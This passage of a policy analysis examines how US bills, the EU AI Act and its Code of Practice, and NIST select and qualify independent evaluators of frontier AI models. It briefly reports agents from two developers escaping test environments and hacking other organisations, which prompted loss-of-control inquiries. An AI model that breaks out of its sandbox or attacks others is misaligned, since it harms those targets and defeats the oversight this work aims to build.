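The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors in the U.S. House of Representatives. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a revised version from Trahan, which Obernolte has not formally joined. It also describes two newer proposals: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress takes yet another approach.

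| Proposal | Who evaluates | Who approves the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | IVOs | CAISI's director, by licence |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | IVOs for very large developers; other third parties for compliance audits | A new Under Secretary of Commerce licenses IVOs; nobody approves the compliance auditors in advance |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | IVOs | A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up the evaluation system |
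| MONITOR Act | IVOs | A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up the evaluation system |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators placed inside AI companies | The government chooses its own staff |
| Anthropic's draft | Independent evaluators | Nobody; evaluators register with the Commerce Department |

The MONITOR Act would also require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. Under the June draft, a mistaken report might go uncorrected until the next audit, but it would not by itself determine whether a model was released. If release depended on approval, an evaluator who missed a danger could let a harmful model onto the market, and one who raised a false alarm could keep a safe model off it. Evaluators might therefore need to meet a stricter licensing standard for release approvals than for periodic audits.

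The SAFE AI Act draft mostly avoids the problem of recognising outside evaluators. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Maloy's promise of "an outside set of eyes". According to Hashim and colleagues, government officials would provide this outside check, testing models before companies used them internally or released them. The government would then have to hire enough people with scarce skills, instead of judging firms that employ them. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to come into effect, giving the government some time to recruit.

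Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the rules for evaluators in Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically evaluate a company and its frontier models. The company could pay them, provided payment did not depend on the results. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have to report it within 72 hours of completing the assessment.

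Registration is quick and tells officials who is doing the work. It would also have avoided a legal duty that nobody is licensed to perform. But being registered doesn't show that an evaluator can do the job, and a developer could choose the least demanding evaluator. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, arguing that it could make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model.

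The July FRONTIER Act already combines the two approaches. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years need an annual compliance audit from a competent third party, who does not need a licence. Only the very largest developers also need a licensed IVO. This division seems sensible, because checking whether a company followed its own framework is closer to ordinary auditing than judging whether the framework is adequate is. An error in the compliance audit also matters less if a licensed assessor is judging the framework.

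### Objections to licensing

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the June draft. Their objections covered the whole bill. Much of the AI industry accepts outside evaluation in some form. OpenAI's proposed framework includes third-party audits, and Anthropic's bill would rely on independent evaluators. The harder question for companies is whether officials should decide which evaluators they can use.

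One objection is that licensing creates a bottleneck. If officials licensed two IVOs and ten developers needed them, the IVOs could charge high prices and companies might wait months. Delays would matter less under section 112 than under the MONITOR Act, because section 112 requires regular audits but does not make a company wait for one before each release. The FRONTIER Act also reduces demand, because its IVO rule covers only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. An audit would be a small expense for any of them.

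Companies could also object that an IVO would see the secrets of several competitors. The bills let developers impose security and confidentiality rules, but the FRONTIER Act removes the June draft's provision letting them impose "access limitations" on IVOs. This change favours the evaluator and is probably right, because a developer that could limit access could also limit what the audit finds. A company's best protection would then be to insist that the IVO work on the company's premises and computers.

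A more serious objection is that the science is immature. Licensing could give official approval to methods that don't work and make it harder for better ones to replace them. Supporters can answer that waiting also has risks, because companies are already hiring auditors under the accord without any standard. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) joined other organisations in telling Senate leaders that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow" and asking for mandatory, independent auditing. This is a good argument for requiring audits soon, but it doesn't show that officials can already tell a competent auditor from an incompetent one. A provisional licence, limited to particular hazards and renewable after a supervised audit, would certify less than the June draft does and could start sooner.

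Some critics of the June draft welcomed the FRONTIER Act's changes. In statements collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, praised the act's "strong auditing provisions" but asked for further improvements. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, called it "meaningfully better" than the June draft.

### Illinois and California

States may require audits before Congress does. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the Illinois legislature passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, shortly before the June draft appeared. The bill requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. This gives auditors time to prepare, and the first audits could become a useful record for anyone who later applies for a federal licence.

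California has come close to requiring audits before. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual independent audits from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. An early version of SB 53, the state's 2025 frontier law, required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before Newsom signed the bill. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that lawmakers introduced new AI bills when their session opened in December, including measures for independent oversight of frontier developers. These bills still have to go through the whole legislative process.

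Federal law could override all of this. The June draft would block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Newsweek. If Congress passed the draft early in 2027 and it displaced the Illinois audits, those audits could not begin until 2030. In the meantime, developers would be subject to a federal audit system that might have no licensed auditors. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought the override made it harmful on balance. The three newest bills leave stronger state laws in place, according to Hashim and colleagues.

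### A clearinghouse that assigns the auditors

In all proposals that rely on IVOs or registered evaluators, the developer seems likely to pick its own evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) instead proposes a federal clearinghouse that would assign auditing firms to audits, oversee them and accredit them against minimum standards. Developers would pay into it through an opt-in fee, which would also help new auditing firms get started.

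The memo compares this with industries such as car-making, where buyers don't rely on the manufacturer's own crash tests. It also argues that two Supreme Court decisions make it harder for federal agencies to do neutral technical work themselves. *Loper Bright* ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. The memo proposes that the government oversee private auditors who do the technical work.

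Neutral assignment would remove an auditor's main reason to please a client, since doing so could not win it the next job. But it would make accreditation more important, because a developer that wanted a good audit could no longer choose the best firm and would have to accept the one the clearinghouse assigned. Either every accredited auditor would need to be good enough for any audit it might be assigned, or the clearinghouse would need to know each auditor's strengths. If auditors were accredited separately for each hazard, the clearinghouse could assign biology audits to those with expertise in biology.

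The fee is the weak point because developers would pay it only if they chose to join. A careful developer might join because customers and governments would find an audit it could not influence more convincing. But the companies that most needed a strict auditor would have the least reason to join, and a developer that disliked its results might leave. Congress could prevent this by making membership compulsory or by barring agencies from buying models from companies outside the system.

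### Certifying people in the United Kingdom

In September 2025, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a roadmap for AI assurance, its term for checking whether AI systems are trustworthy. The roadmap considered similar options: certifying professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting the firms that employ them. It covers the whole market, from hiring software to medical tools, not only frontier models.

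The government judged that professional certification was the most promising place to start. An accreditation body needs a settled standard to check firms against, and AI assurance has few. Officials can describe what a competent person should know before they can agree on exactly how that person should test a model. The government therefore planned to bring organisations together to develop a code of ethics and a skills framework for the profession, which could later support a certification scheme. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

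This reasoning fits frontier evaluation fairly well. Much of the skill is held by a small number of people who move between companies, charities and government. If three of a firm's best testers resign, the firm may stay accredited until its next inspection even though it can no longer do the work. Certificates held by the testers themselves would move with them. Certification could also be introduced one hazard at a time, since an examiner can assess a virologist without knowing about cyberattacks.

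A government that relied on certified professionals would still have to inspect the organisation employing them before giving it a dangerous model. No individual has all the abilities that a frontier evaluation needs, and certifying specialists individually doesn't establish that they work well together. Nor does it establish that their employer can keep an unreleased model secure, pay for enough computing or resist pressure from a client. The certificates would shorten the inspection, because inspectors could spend less time on the staff and more on the computers, contracts and records of past tests.

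## How does the European Union choose and qualify outside evaluators?

The European Union also relies heavily on the credentials of individuals. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf, and officials judge whether those experts are competent. Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice must also engage external evaluators, and each developer judges the competence of the evaluators it engages.

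Both routes mainly concern models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the draft Great American AI Act.

### Experts who test for the Commission

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and can evaluate one on two grounds under *Article 92* of the Act. It can check whether a developer is complying with the Act if the information it has already requested is insufficient, and it can investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from a panel of scientists. It must consult the board of member states' representatives before either kind of evaluation.

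Under the conditions in *Article 68*, outside experts must have "particular expertise and competence" in AI, be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. They must be able to demonstrate all of this, but the Act doesn't specify how. Its competence requirement is about as vague as the "demonstrated ability" test in H.R. 9363.

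The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for choosing outside evaluators. It came into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can publish a call for experts and may keep a standing list of those who qualify. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or buy the work through public procurement, as the AI Office has done for other evaluation support. The regulation requires no degree, trial or past evaluation, and leaves the selection criteria to each call.

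"Expert" apparently includes organisations, since the Commission has to consider whether an expert shares ownership, management or staff with a provider. It must also consider any contracts the expert has had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. This could count against the most experienced candidates, because almost anyone who has tested an unreleased model has signed a confidentiality agreement with its developer. The Commission only has to take such contracts into account, though, so officials can presumably treat a confidentiality agreement as less serious than a well-paid consultancy contract.

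The Commission can demand much stronger access than the voluntary American and British agreements provide. This includes every level of access that the developer's own employees have, even to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would show what the testers did. A developer that refuses access risks a fine.

Developers can object to an expert but cannot veto one. The Commission may end an appointment if an objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the legal criteria. It may also end one if the expert fails to protect secrets or if changed circumstances cast serious doubt on the expert's independence.

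### The scientific panel

The panel is probably the Commission's quickest source of experts, because the Commission can appoint panel members without a new call. The Commission named the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They serve for two years and mostly advise, for example on evaluation methods and on which models pose systemic risk.

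A majority of the panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model, and the office has two weeks to decide whether to act. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority because of the alert's possible implications for the developer. The panel could thus prompt an evaluation that its own members carry out. If an appointment would affect a member's impartiality in a current panel task, the Commission must reassign that task.

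The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) set out what applicants needed:

- a relevant doctorate, or comparable experience
- a professional record that shows "proven scientific impact" in research on AI or its effects
- expertise in at least one of eight areas, which range from testing models' capabilities to measuring the computing power used in training
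- no job or contract with an AI provider, either when applying or while serving

Applicants also had to declare the past five years' jobs, consultancies and research funding.

At least four-fifths of the scientific panel's members must be nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with no more than three from any one of these countries. The Commission wanted fair geographical representation, but also some people from elsewhere for "diverse perspectives". The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 11 members from other countries, one fewer than the maximum. The quota could exclude a leading American or British specialist from the panel, but the July 2026 regulation sets no quota for experts appointed from outside the panel.

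Most members are academics, though some come from organisations that test models. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested OpenAI models before release.

These criteria suit an advisory panel better than a testing team. A specialist in measuring computing power has qualified for the panel, and the Commission could appoint that person directly to a biology evaluation. It would presumably choose someone more suitable, but the rules don't guarantee it. Members also serve in a personal capacity and may not delegate their responsibilities. A professor can design a test and interpret its results, but probably wouldn't have the engineers and secure computers to run it.

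The AI Office would have to supply much of that support. Pisonero Hernández reported in June 2026 that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100.

### The first cases

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. By 6 December there was no public sign that it had appointed experts to evaluate such a model.

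The most likely candidates are models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents got out of test environments that summer and hacked other organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relayed a Euronews report that both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. The office then sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said its first requests covered security, "external evaluation" and how developers monitor the use of their models. On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents.

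In December the Commission told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open that month or in January.

The requests could lead to an Article 92 evaluation. To check compliance, the Commission has to ask for information first and can evaluate the model only if the answers are insufficient. It could investigate systemic risk without that step. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that the law covers incidents during testing.

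### Evaluators whom developers choose

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is voluntary, and following it is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the Act. Not every developer has signed it; Meta refused in July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its chapter on safety and security. The Commission had appointed the nine of them as independent experts to lead the drafting, and three now sit on the scientific panel.

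An early draft of the Code called for testing by the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators", as The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* reported. The final version no longer names the AI Office as a tester, but it defines a qualified evaluator. Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a developer must normally have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test it for each such risk. Four risks always count as systemic under the Code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

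The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets three conditions for being adequately qualified:

1. The evaluator has "significant domain expertise" in the risk and is "technically skilled and experienced in conducting model evaluations".
2. It has "appropriate internal and external information security protocols in place".
3. It has agreed to protect commercial secrets, if it needs access to them.

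To count as independent, an outside evaluator must also have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and reach its conclusions free of the developer's control.

Degrees and years of experience come from a separate provision on evaluation teams, which must combine technical skill with knowledge of the hazard. It lists "indicative qualifications", any one of which can be enough:

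- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk
- having designed an evaluation method that is published and either peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new

The provision seems to be mainly about developers' own teams, but it is a natural guide to what "expertise" means for outsiders. Because it is only a guide, a developer could engage a skilled tester who has none of the listed qualifications. A virologist with a doctorate who has never tested a model would meet the list but still lack the required experience in model evaluations.

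The Code's definition is better than the one in H.R. 9363 in two ways: an organisation can't qualify just by having built a model, and it must be competent in the particular risk it will test.

The Code also requires the developer to give evaluators adequate computing power and access, including, where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The developer must also allow enough time, which the Code suggests is at least 20 business days for most evaluations. It may not store or analyse outside evaluators' test runs without their permission. These requirements make it harder for a developer to hire a good evaluator and then obstruct its work.

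### When a developer may go without one

A developer doesn't need an external evaluator for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must not pose materially different risks. The exemption mostly helps developers of smaller or cheaper models, since a new flagship model will usually score higher than its predecessor.

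The other exemption applies when a developer looks for a qualified evaluator but fails to appoint one. The developer must have started the search early, and the Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer can still release the model, but it must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the absence of an external evaluator in its report to the AI Office.

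A search of 20 business days followed by a 20-day evaluation takes eight weeks, not counting the time needed to negotiate a contract or check the evaluator's security. A developer that starts looking a month before release will probably not finish in time, and the AI Office could reasonably reject its claim to have searched early.

The exemption avoids a problem in the draft Great American AI Act, which would require developers to hire a licensed auditor even if none existed. But the Code sets no minimum fee and doesn't specify how much more cautious a developer must be without the test. A developer could advertise unattractive terms, receive no good applications and then add a little to its estimate of the risk. The AI Office would have to notice this from the developer's own account of the search.

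After release, developers must also give an "adequate number" of independent outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and must publish the criteria for assessing applications. They may normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days. Newcomers can use these evaluations to build a record, because the Code doesn't explicitly require these evaluators to be "adequately qualified".

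The Code doesn't require developers to publish their criteria for choosing evaluators for tests before release. They only have to explain their choice to the AI Office, so an organisation that hopes to do this work might never find out what the developer was looking for. Publishing the criteria for tests both before and after release would take developers very little effort.

### Which organisations would pass?

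The table applies both tests to invented examples. Under Article 92, much would also depend on the criteria in the Commission's call.

| Organisation | Code of Practice | Article 92 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing company that several developers pay | Passes if it doesn't depend financially on the developer whose model it tests | Uncertain; the Commission must weigh its contracts with all developers |
| University biology group with published model tests but no secure computers | Fails on security, unless working on the developer's premises is enough | Could pass if it has access to someone else's secure systems |
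| Professor with a PhD in AI who has never tested a model | Fails for lack of experience | Could pass; the rules don't explicitly require testing experience |
| New non-profit that has tested only released models | Could pass; the Code doesn't require experience with unreleased ones | Could pass |
| Rival frontier developer | No explicit bar, if it can manage the conflict of interest | Fails, because it is itself a provider |

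The university group would qualify more easily under Article 92 than under the Code. The Code requires an evaluator to have security protocols in place, while under Article 92 the Commission considers whether an expert "has in place or has access to" them. The Commission could therefore provide a skilled group with a secure place to work.

A rival developer could more easily qualify as an independent evaluator under the Code, which defines independence only in relation to the developer whose model is being tested. But few companies would invite a competitor to examine an unreleased model.

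### Who checks the developer's choice?

Under the Code, a developer can choose its evaluator, pay it and decide that it is qualified. The ban on financial dependence limits this somewhat, but the Code sets no threshold. A small non-profit that gets 30% of its income from one developer might consider itself independent, and the developer would have little reason to disagree.

The AI Office sees the developer's explanation only when the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the office allows a delay. By then the evaluator has finished its work. If officials think the evaluator was a poor choice, they can ask questions or start enforcement, but people may already be using the model.

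The developer's report must also include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. These could reveal a badly broken test, but not reliably. If a faulty tool spoiled 13% of attempts, five samples would include a spoiled one only about half the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, from which it could learn much more about an evaluator's skill than from a list of doctorates.

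An official can confirm a doctorate or a publication in minutes, but these credentials belong to individuals, who may leave the organisation. Neither the Code nor the July 2026 regulation requires the organisation itself to undergo a supervised trial or a proficiency test. The Commission could add such a test to its next call for experts without changing the law.

The Code's drafters have not published a specific reason for letting developers choose their evaluators. Their statement accompanying the chapter refers generally to difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. They expected only about 5–15 companies to have to follow the systemic-risk rules, so they may have thought the AI Office could examine each company's choices closely. They also warned that hundreds of models might cross the computing threshold within a few years, and the office would then need far more staff to examine those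 choices.

Officials have recognised that the standard needs work. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on an AI Office workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence.

### Why notified bodies don't do this work

EU member states designate organisations called "notified bodies" to assess whether certain products, such as many medical devices, meet EU law before they go on sale. These are often commercial inspection companies. The AI Act also uses notified bodies for some high-risk AI systems, such as certain biometric systems and AI in products that already need an outside check.

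The EU doesn't use notified bodies, which national authorities designate, for general-purpose models. These models have their own chapter of the AI Act, and their developers don't need a certificate from a notified body before release. The Commission supervises the models centrally.

The separation probably exists because a notified body checks a product against requirements for its intended purpose. A system that matches faces at a border has a fairly clear job, so an assessor can measure how often it makes mistakes. The Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to become part of many different systems. The developer of such a model can't list everything people will use it for, and there is no agreed standard for when it is safe enough.

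A company can still act as both a notified body and an external evaluator under the Code. In the first role, it may assess a high-risk product that contains a general-purpose model. In the second, it could offer to test the model itself. Its designation as a notified body would be useful evidence that it is managed impartially and keeps good records, but the developer would still have to establish that the company's staff understood the hazard and had experience testing models.

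## How can a consortium qualify when no member could alone?

A notified body that wanted to test frontier models could fill the gaps in its skills by teaming up with a biology laboratory and a company that is good at elicitation. The members of this joint team would apply together to carry out an evaluation and would be responsible for the result. Officials would call the team a consortium, but they also use the word for a body that hundreds of organisations join to advise an agency. The members of an advisory body like this, or membership consortium, don't answer for any evaluation.

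### The AI Safety Institute Consortium

In November 2023, NIST invited organisations to join a membership consortium that would help the new US AI Safety Institute work out how to measure advanced AI. The official notice, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), asked applicants for a letter describing the role they would play, their expertise, and the products, data or other capabilities they would bring. Applicants needed expertise in only one of 17 listed areas, which ranged from red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) to workforce skills and economic analysis. Members could also offer models, computing infrastructure or space for workshops.

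NIST selected members on a first come, first served basis from the applicants that sent complete letters. That is a reasonable way to fill a research forum, but it makes membership very weak evidence that an organisation can evaluate a frontier model. Applicants did not have to describe a past evaluation or perform one, and NIST estimates that its current application form takes about five minutes.

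Each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement, the same type that NIST has with OpenMined. Members commit to work with NIST and the other participants, but the notice doesn't make any member responsible for another's work. More than 200 organisations had joined by February 2024, and the total later passed 280. Members include state and local governments, nonprofits, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*.

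In its announcement, NIST credits the consortium with "laying a foundation for global AI metrology", the science of measuring AI, but doesn't name a finished test or standard, which makes it harder to tell what the consortium produced.

That announcement, in May 2026, renamed the body the NIST AI Consortium and widened its goals to include innovation and the use of American AI. Existing members could stay if they signed an amended agreement. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* describes six task groups. One writes preliminary drafts of testing standards, and another makes templates for documenting models and datasets. A third, which NIST is restarting from the old consortium, shares ways to measure chemical and biological risks. NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which suggests they had slowed or stopped.

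NIST has also changed the expertise it wants. Its call, updated in October 2026, replaces "AI" with "super intelligence" and lists 11 areas. The list no longer includes AI safety, fairness or red-teaming, but it keeps testing methods and adds security vulnerabilities.

NIST now screens every applicant, and only people named in a member's agreement can take part, even informally. For research groups that work on national security, NIST chooses the members at its sole discretion and applies extra security rules, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026). Members may describe their participation only in a fixed statement, which includes a disclaimer that NIST doesn't evaluate commercial products through the consortium. The rule is sensible because it stops an evaluator from advertising its membership as a qualification.

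### A consortium written into law

S. 3952, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, would require a similar body by law. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced it in February 2026. The Senate Commerce Committee approved an earlier version by voice vote in 2024, according to MeriTalk.

A bill before the U.S. Senate would give NIST's director 180 days from enactment to set up a "CAISI Consortium", with members from universities, federal laboratories, companies of all sizes and civil society. The bill specifically includes evaluators, alongside developers and users of AI. The director would have to consult the consortium at least quarterly and report to Congress each year on what its members had contributed. These reports would make it much easier to judge whether the consortium was useful.

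The bill has almost no test of competence for members. It refers to "expertise in matters relating to artificial intelligence", but the phrase comes at the end of the list of members and may apply only to civil society. This matters little for a body that gives advice. Members also would not have access to confidential material, which only the centre and the company that supplied it could see.

The bill would also bar any entity under the "ownership, control, or influence" of the government of China or another adversary country from using the centre's resources. Because the test is control and not location, as in H.R. 9363, the bar could apply to a Chinese state-owned company's subsidiary in California. However, the definition covers only control that could expose classified information or disrupt a contract that requires access to it, so a company with no classified work might not be barred.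 The bill also leaves unclear whether a seat in the consortium counts as one of the centre's resources. The director would have to write criteria for identifying barred entities, and could use them to settle both points.

### Three tests for a joint team

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen. Four organisations apply together to find out, each with only one of the four skills the work needs. A biology laboratory understands the hazard, a small firm is good at elicitation, a university group designs tests and analyses the results, and a computing company can run an unreleased model securely.

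None of the four could qualify alone. Whether they qualify as a team depends on which test the government applies.

| Test | Result for this team | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every member meets every requirement | Fails | Excludes teams whose members have different skills |
| The members meet the requirements together | Passes | A member can lend its name and do no work |
| A responsible lead qualifies, and each task goes to a member qualified for it | Passes only if one member can show that it can lead | Depends on what the lead has to prove |

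Requiring every member to have every skill defeats the purpose of a consortium, because any organisation that passed could have applied alone. But a government should apply rules on honesty and secrecy to each member that handles sensitive material, even if it lets members pool their skills. If one member leaks the model, the others' precautions achieve little. Members without secure computers could still meet the secrecy rules by working only on the computing company's machines.

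Pooling the members' capabilities is too generous a test on its own, because the four organisations would pass even if the biologists had only signed a letter of support and the elicitation firm planned to write the biology questions itself.

The test with a responsible lead avoids this by matching each task to a member that can do it. Deciding what the lead must prove is harder. If the lead had to be able to carry out the whole evaluation, this team would fail, and so would almost any team formed because no member could do the work alone. It is more useful to require that the lead can manage the work, combine the findings and defend the conclusion. The elicitation firm might meet that requirement if it had run similar projects before.

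The consortium's lead must be able to work out what the results mean, because that job doesn't belong to any one specialist. Suppose the model gives vague answers about a laboratory procedure. The biologists might conclude that it doesn't know the procedure, while the elicitation firm might recognise a disguised refusal. The statisticians might point out that there were too few questions to be sure either way. If each member submits its own chapter and nobody reconciles them, the report could describe the model as harmless.

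Four members' good individual records don't show that they can work together in this way. A supervised trial on an open model would be much better evidence, particularly if the assessor planted a fault that one member would notice only by talking to another.

### What procurement law already settles

Governments have bought work from joint teams for decades, and their procurement rules deal with some of the same problems. In the EU, Article 63 of Directive 2014/24, which applies to larger contracts awarded by public bodies in the member states, lets a bidder rely on another organisation's capacities whatever the legal link between them. Members of a group can rely on each other in the same way. The bidder must prove that it will have those resources, for example with a written commitment from the organisation that owns them.

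Article 63 is stricter about professional qualifications and relevant experience. The organisation that has them must do the work that requires them, so the biologists in the example would have to do the biology. The buyer must also check that the biologists meet the criterion for which the team relies on them, and can require a member of the group, not a subcontractor, to perform certain critical tasks.

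Eligibility rules usually apply to every organisation involved in a bid. In a tender for computer infrastructure, the Indian Ocean Commission (2025), an intergovernmental organisation, applied them to every consortium member, every subcontractor and any entity whose capacity the bidder relied on. Article 63 also lets buyers require joint liability from any organisation whose financial strength a bidder relies on. Qarku Vlorë (2025), a regional authority in Albania, made this liability automatic in an infrastructure tender.

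In *Caruter* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice rejected an Italian rule that required the lead of a group to meet the selection criteria and do most of the work. Buyers can reserve critical tasks for the group's members, but they can't impose a blanket rule that the lead must do the largest share of the work. A European government that wanted a responsible lead for an evaluation would therefore do better to define the lead's tasks than to require it to do a set percentage of the work.

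The other ruling, *Esaprojekt* (2017), came under the previous directive. It held that a company can't claim the experience of a group it belonged to unless it actually took part in the relevant work. The same rule would help an official assess an applicant that says it "took part in an international testing exercise" but never ran a model.

A joint venture formed for a particular contract has no record of its own. When one bids for an American contract reserved for small businesses, the Small Business Administration's rules require agencies to consider each partner's earlier work as well as any the venture has done. Under the administration's mentor-protégé programme, a large company can form a venture with a small one. The agency awarding the contract may not require the small partner to meet on its own the criteria that other bidders must meet, as long as the partners have the necessary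 experience between them. To stop large companies from using small ones as a front, the small partner must do at least 40% of the venture's work.

A voluntary agreement with CAISI isn't a purchase, so procurement rules would not bind its director when deciding whether a "consortium of entities" qualifies under H.R. 9363. The director could still copy them. The EU's condition on experience would be the most useful one to copy, because it prevents the easiest form of cheating and places almost no burden on honest teams.

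### How the EU's AI Office chose its teams

The AI Office has already selected joint teams for this kind of work. In July 2025 the Commission opened a tender for outside help in assessing the risks of general-purpose models. *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a listing on the Romanian tender site licitatia.ro, gives the tender's estimated value as €9.33 million. An advance notice had put it at €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*.

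The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, divides the work into six lots. Five cover risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and "sociotechnical" risks, which arise from the way people and institutions use AI. The sixth is for software and cloud computing to test AI agents. A team therefore needs to be good at evaluating only one risk, unlike an applicant for a licence under the draft Great American AI Act.

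Even one lot involves several kinds of work. The contractors run workshops with the AI Office on how harm might occur, set thresholds, and build tests that only the Commission will hold. They also fit existing public tests into the same framework, write a standard reporting procedure, and brief the office on new developments. On request, they carry out complex evaluations such as uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task by comparing them with people who attempt it without the model.

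The notice sets out these tasks but not the qualifications, which the Commission normally puts in separate tender specifications. Its own purchases follow the EU's Financial Regulation instead of Directive 2014/24, but the approach is similar. In a joint bid, the Commission usually assesses the group's financial and technical capacity as a whole and checks each member for grounds for exclusion, such as fraud. The members are normally jointly and severally liable, so the Commission can recover an entire loss from any one of them.

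A team led by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, won the CBRN lot. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026), FAR.AI contributes red-teaming, SecureBio assesses biological threats, and SaferAI models risks. The three subcontractors are GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for CBRN threats, and Equistamp for building evaluations. This arrangement looks much like the test with a responsible lead, although the announcement doesn't explain how the Commission scored the bid.

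SecureBio (2026) calls the same team's three subcontractors "consortium members". The wording hardly matters in an announcement, but the legal difference is large. A member of the bidding group normally answers to the Commission for the whole contract, while a subcontractor answers to whoever hired it. An official who later sees "member of an EU evaluation consortium" on an application should ask whether the applicant belonged to the bidding group or was a subcontractor.

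The funding is modest for a consortium of six organisations. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the CBRN lot's value as €1.8 million. If the final contract was close to that, each organisation would get an average of €100,000 a year over three years, roughly enough for one specialist.

For the sociotechnical lot, the AI Office chose a different kind of organisation, the research consultancy Technopolis Group, which had already helped the office prepare the Code of Practice. Technopolis is working with the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford until the end of 2028. A consultancy that often runs large studies may be well suited to coordinating specialists, but it would depend heavily on them to notice a badly designed test.

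The same organisations recur in this small field. FAR.AI is also a red-teaming subcontractor on the manipulation lot, and SecureBio earlier won an award from CAISI to develop biological evaluations. This gives SecureBio a record with two governments, but also means a blind spot in its methods could affect both. An official comparing bids should also check that two teams aren't relying on the same few people at the same time.

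### South Korea's knockout competition

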